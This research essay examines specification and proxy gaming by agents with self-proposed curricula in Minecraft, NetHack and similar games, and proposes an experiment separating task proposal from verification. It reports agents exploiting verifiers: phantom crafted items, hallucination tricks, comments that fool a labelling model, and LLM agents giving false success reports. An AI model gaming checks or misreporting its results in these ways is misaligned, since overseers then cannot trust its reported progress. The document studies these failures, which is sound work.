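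Task variety discourages narrow shortcuts much more than general ones. If a curriculum draws evenly from 100 tasks, a trick that works on one task can earn reward in at most 1 percent of attempts, while a trick that gets past the verifier on 60 tasks can earn it in up to 60 percent. So we should expect fewer exploits like the boat's, and a larger proportion that target the verifier. The experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* fit this pattern, since gaming increased with the number of prompts on which the same shortcut worked.

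Dharna and colleagues give an example of a general trick. People watched a robot on screen and judged whether its claw was holding an object. The robot learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Changing the task would probably not have helped, because the same trick should work with a cup, a ball or a spoon.

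Wider exploration can also uncover shortcuts that a narrower search would miss. In a NetHack experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, researchers rewarded an agent for whatever a language model considered progress. The agent had to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate that monsters are other creatures. The game environment recorded a success when a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, so the agent appeared to succeed in 40 percent of attempts.

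Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole. The researchers speculated that the language model's guidance helped the agent explore better and reach rarer parts of the game. An agent that seeks variety could find more loopholes for the same reason. The NetHack check had this loophole even though it read the game directly rather than relying on a model's output, so checks of this kind still need testing in unusual situations.

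### Skills that have to work again

A fake success should cause trouble later if the agent needs an item it only appeared to make. The best evidence comes from VPT, OpenAI's project to train Minecraft agents on videos of people playing. Dharna and colleagues explain that if a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use it, but the reward function counted it.

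When OpenAI trained its general model with reinforcement learning, the agent learned to collect these phantom items. It got the reward for a crafting table but had no table, so it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe. Another agent, which started from a model trained only on the first minutes of human games, avoided this problem. Once an agent regularly earns the later rewards, it loses far more reward by collecting a phantom item than it gains, so Dharna and colleagues expect it to stop.

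So later tasks can correct a shortcut, but only if the agent is already good enough to reach them. The weaker agent, which needed the correction more, never reached those tasks.

Voyager's library has a similar limitation, because reuse exposes a bad skill only if a later task depends on it. If each new task has a 10 percent chance of using a program, the agent is almost certain to run it again within 100 tasks, but if the chance is 1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that it won't. A faulty program for making planks should therefore be exposed quickly, while one for dyeing wool may stay in the library indefinitely.

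Reuse is a useful check on basic skills, but a varied curriculum can weaken that check for specialized ones. Voyager's proposer avoids repeating tasks, so it seldom gives the agent a reason to run a specialized program again. A designer who wants to rely on reuse as a check should schedule repeat tests.

### Diversity is also a proxy

Voyager's standing goal, to discover "as many diverse things as possible", is a sensible proxy for becoming a capable player, but an agent can pursue diversity without becoming more capable.

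Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the game Pokémon Red that earned a reward whenever the screen looked unlike any it had seen before. The reward helped it leave the first room, but once outside, it stopped exploring and stayed in a part of town with moving water, flowers and passers-by, because the animations kept producing new images. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem.

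Language models can misjudge how diverse a set of tasks is. ACES, a system for generating programming puzzles, used one language model to write puzzles and another to label the skills each required, aiming to fill an archive with every combination of ten skills. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the writing model started adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use, and the labelling model copied these claims into its labels. The archive appeared full and varied, although much of the code was simple and irrelevant. The fix was to hide the comments from the labelling model.

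Voyager is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't reward GPT-4 for a diversity score or keep only the proposals that raise one. The risk would be greater in a system that trained its proposer on such a score. In one robotics test of PAIRED, the component that set the challenges seemed to make the task harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. This increased the component's reward, which was the difference between the two agents' scores, but didn't produce a useful curriculum. The researchers never established how the component distinguished the two agents.

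### Items, distance and completed tasks

Wang and colleagues compare Voyager with other agents by the number of different items it obtains, the distance it travels and the tools it makes. None of these measures depends on the critic's output. If the critic approved programs that did nothing, the item count would not rise, so the results are evidence that Voyager's programs often worked. But optimizing these measures directly could raise most of them without making the agent better at the game.

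A count of unique items alone can't distinguish an agent that makes more advanced tools from one that makes the same wooden items from different trees. From one kind of tree, a Minecraft player can make planks, slabs, stairs, a fence, a gate, a door, a trapdoor, a pressure plate, a button, a sign and a boat, and each of these counts as a different item for each kind of wood. An agent that visited six kinds of forest could therefore collect 66 unique items, slightly more than Voyager's average of 63, without ever making a stone tool. Voyager didn't do this, and its item lists include iron tools in every run.

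Distance travelled is even easier to raise. Wang and colleagues report that Voyager travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents, which often stayed in one area. Staying in one area limits what an agent can discover, but a few lines of code that walk in one direction would also cover a lot of ground. An agent that wandered for an hour looking for iron would also score higher than one that noticed iron near its starting point. The experiments count rounds of prompting instead of playing time, so a long walk can use as few rounds as a short one.

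The number of completed tasks is the weakest of the three measures because the proposer and the verifier can both inflate it. The proposer can split "Mine 10 logs" into several smaller tasks, and each false positive from the verifier counts as a completion, even if the task was impossible.

Measures with prerequisites, such as making a diamond pickaxe, are harder to inflate because the agent can't skip the earlier steps. Voyager's transfer test was stronger for the same reason. Keeping the measure out of the agent's instructions also helps. An item count is very close to what Voyager's prompt asks for, so it mostly measures how well the agent followed its instructions.

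### A team with one fixed goal

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes almost the opposite approach to Voyager's. The researchers put four agents, all running Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, into a new Minecraft world and gave them one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, a boss in a separate region called the End. The agents controlled their players through Mineflayer, as Voyager does, but the researchers gave them no curriculum, skill library or advice about the game.

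The team wrote and ran 2,783 programs and died 605 times. It killed the dragon 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program. The server's log shows that one of the players, bulicame, earned the game's achievement for killing the dragon. Cheat commands were off, and none of the programs used a server command, so the evidence for the win is very strong.

The agents still chose their own intermediate tasks. They divided up the work, built a portal, collected the materials for twelve Eyes of Ender and used the eyes to find and open the way to the End. The run therefore combined self-chosen tasks with a final test that no agent could change. Most steps also depended on the actual result of an earlier one, which made false claims of success less useful.

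Agents did make two such claims. In one case, an agent's program printed a message about a success that hadn't happened. The agent corrected it two minutes later, explaining that the program had printed the message without checking the result. In the other case, an agent called janesick reported returning with twelve blaze powder one second after its player had burned to death. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

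Neither claim could have counted toward the win, because a player needs real blaze powder to make an Eye of Ender and the log records only the dragon's actual death. Voyager has no final test like this to expose a false success. The Argon run suggests that honest corrections help but matter less when the goal depends on real intermediate results.

A fifth agent, the Observer, followed the run without playing. It was instructed to check the players' claims against the record and report any specification gaming, and it reported none. The Observer ran on the same model as the players, Gemini 4 Argon, so it may have overlooked the same problems they did. The researchers also reviewed a sample of the logs themselves and found no gaming. Their review makes the finding more credible, but the sample didn't cover every program.

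### Resetting the dragon

One of the team's tactics is harder to classify. The dragon sometimes got stuck, and the agents worked out that it would reset if every player left the End. The quickest way to leave was to jump into the void and die, because dead players return to their beds in the ordinary world. About seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four players did this within six minutes, which caused the empty region to unload and the dragon to reset.

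This tactic could reasonably be called an exploit, because it relies on how the game stores regions with no players in them, which has nothing to do with fighting a dragon. The agents' general instructions were also to pursue the objective "rather than exploit flaws of the environment". If the dragon getting stuck counts as a flaw, the storage behaviour that frees it does too.

But the goal was to kill the dragon by any means the rules of survival mode allow, and human players also jump into the void to get home. More importantly, the reset didn't cause or imitate the win. The team needed almost ten more hours, mostly because ten crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon. One agent eventually found that the players could climb stacks of dirt beside the pillars and break the crystals by hand.

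On balance, the reset was a shortcut but not proxy gaming, since the team still had to achieve what the researchers wanted. It would have been gaming if leaving the End had lowered the dragon's health or triggered the achievement by mistake, or if the researchers had wanted to test whether the team could win without exploiting the game's quirks. Whether a tactic counts as gaming depends on the goal, which was unusually easy to state in this case.

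### What one run can show

Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, the first they launched, and note that it can't show how reliably the method works. The run also had no control condition, so the lack of gaming could be due to the fixed goal, the instructions against exploiting flaws, the difficulty of faking the win, or the model itself. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the run without the instructions, and with a curriculum that proposes new tasks.

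The run also put little optimization pressure on the agents. They kept notes and reused code, but the researchers describe no training on the results. An agent trained on thousands of dragon fights would have many more chances to discover a trick and learn to repeat it.

The hours and deaths are also poor measures of competence. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* compares the run with a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon in 3 hours and 56 minutes, with one death, on a harder setting. But that agent had 37 ready-made tools for playing Minecraft, while the Argon team wrote its own. At least four of the team's deaths were deliberate, so an agent that always avoided dying might have taken longer to win.

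### Separating the tasks from the verifier

A good test of whether open-ended proposals reduce proxy gaming has to vary the tasks and the verifier separately. Many existing comparisons change both at once or only one of them. The SIMA Team's experiments in ASKA can't settle the question because the team measured success differently for fixed and proposed tasks.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) provides the fixed-task half of the comparison. It reports on language models trained on a fixed set of school mathematics problems and rewarded by a judge that couldn't see the correct answers. The models had little room to reason, which kept their accuracy low. During training, the judge's pass rate rose from about 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent. These figures imply that the judge accepted at least 65 percent of wrong answers at the start and at least 92 percent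 at the end. When exact answers determined the reward instead, the pass rate didn't inflate.

The paper also points out that the gap between claimed and real success can't exceed the failure rate. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time can't inflate its score by more than 5 percentage points. Automatic curricula keep moving to tasks that the agent often fails, so a good curriculum may give an unreliable judge more failures to mistake for successes.

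Most evidence on proposed tasks comes from settings with reliable answers. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems the model had proposed, with answers supplied by a program interpreter, and roughly doubled its accuracy on a fresh exam. *Propose, Solve, Verify* found that performance improved steadily with the number of generated programming questions. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) surveys systems that learn from their own tasks and finds that most of them work in areas like these, where a program can check the result.

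Letting a model judge its own answers isn't always harmful. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) had one model generate and judge answers, and the model's accuracy still improved. The researchers collected several verdicts on each answer and kept only the cases where the verdicts mostly agreed. The model also became a better judge after one round of training. A test therefore has to measure how much harm a particular judge does instead of assuming that self-verification fails.

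### A two-by-two test

Minecraft would suit such a test well. Researchers would train agents under four conditions:

| | A model's verdicts decide the reward | The game's state decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed list of tasks** | Same tasks throughout, graded from video | Same tasks throughout, graded by a program |
| **Tasks from a language model** | New tasks as the agent improves, graded from video | New tasks as the agent improves, graded by a program |

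The proposer could set only tasks that a program can check, such as obtaining an item during the attempt or killing a particular creature. Both the model and the game would check every attempt in all four conditions, but only one of the two results would affect training. The fixed and proposed tasks should start out equally difficult, because a list of easy tasks leaves little room for false successes. Each condition would need several training runs, since thousands of attempts by one agent are weak evidence of how another would turn out.

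The main measurement is the gap between claimed and real success. If $s$ is the true success rate, $f$ the share of failures that the model passes and $n$ the share of successes that it rejects, the gap is

$$G = (1-s)f - sn.$$

The researchers should also report $f$, because the two kinds of error can cancel out. With a true success rate of 50 percent, a judge that passes 20 percent of failures and rejects 20 percent of successes has a gap of zero. They should measure both the gap and $f$ at several points in training, since gaming may appear only later. For agents like Voyager that don't train, they could instead raise the number of retries from 4 to 16 and then 64.

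Planting a known flaw in the verifier would help measure proxy gaming. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does this with a language model that has to translate every digit of a number by a given rule. The verifier checks only the end of the answer, while a separate check covers all of it, so the researchers can tell whether a higher reward reflects better answers. A Minecraft verifier could similarly accept rotten flesh collected earlier as proof that the agent has just killed a zombie. Researchers could then measure how quickly agents in each condition began to rely on the flaw.

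The gap can also grow without gaming, because an improving agent's remaining failures may be harder for the model to recognize. When the game determines the reward, the agent gains nothing by fooling the model, so those conditions measure this effect. Suppose the final gap with fixed tasks is 30 points when the model determines the reward and 5 when the game does, and with proposed tasks it is 20 and 10. Rewards based on the model's judgments then added 25 points to the gap with fixed tasks and 10 with proposed tasks, so proposing tasks reduced gaming by 15 points.

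The possible results would have different implications:

| Growth in the gap that the model's verdicts add | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Similar for fixed and proposed tasks | Proposing tasks gives little protection, and effort should go into the verifier |
| Smaller for proposed tasks throughout | Proposing tasks protects the agent, at least for the amount of training tested |
| Smaller for proposed tasks at first, then similar | Proposing tasks only delays gaming |
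| Larger for proposed tasks | The agent has learned more general tricks, or the proposer has moved toward tasks the model misjudges |
| Close to zero for both | The model is accurate enough for these tasks, or the training was too weak to expose its faults |

If proposed tasks made the gap larger, researchers could swap tasks between agents to help explain why. They could give the final agent the tasks from the start of training. If the model marked many more of that agent's failures as successes than it had for the untrained agent, the final agent would have learned to fool the model. They could also give the untrained agent the latest tasks. If the model misjudged those attempts unusually often, the proposer would have drifted toward tasks that are hard to judge.

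Even a gap of zero wouldn't prove that the proposed tasks were worthwhile. Bailey and colleagues' theorem-writing model drifted toward useless problems even with a perfect verifier. The test should end with a few difficult goals that none of the agents trained on, such as making a diamond pickaxe from nothing in a new world. If the agents with proposed tasks did no better on these goals than those with the fixed list, the curriculum would have avoided one kind of gaming without teaching them anything more useful.
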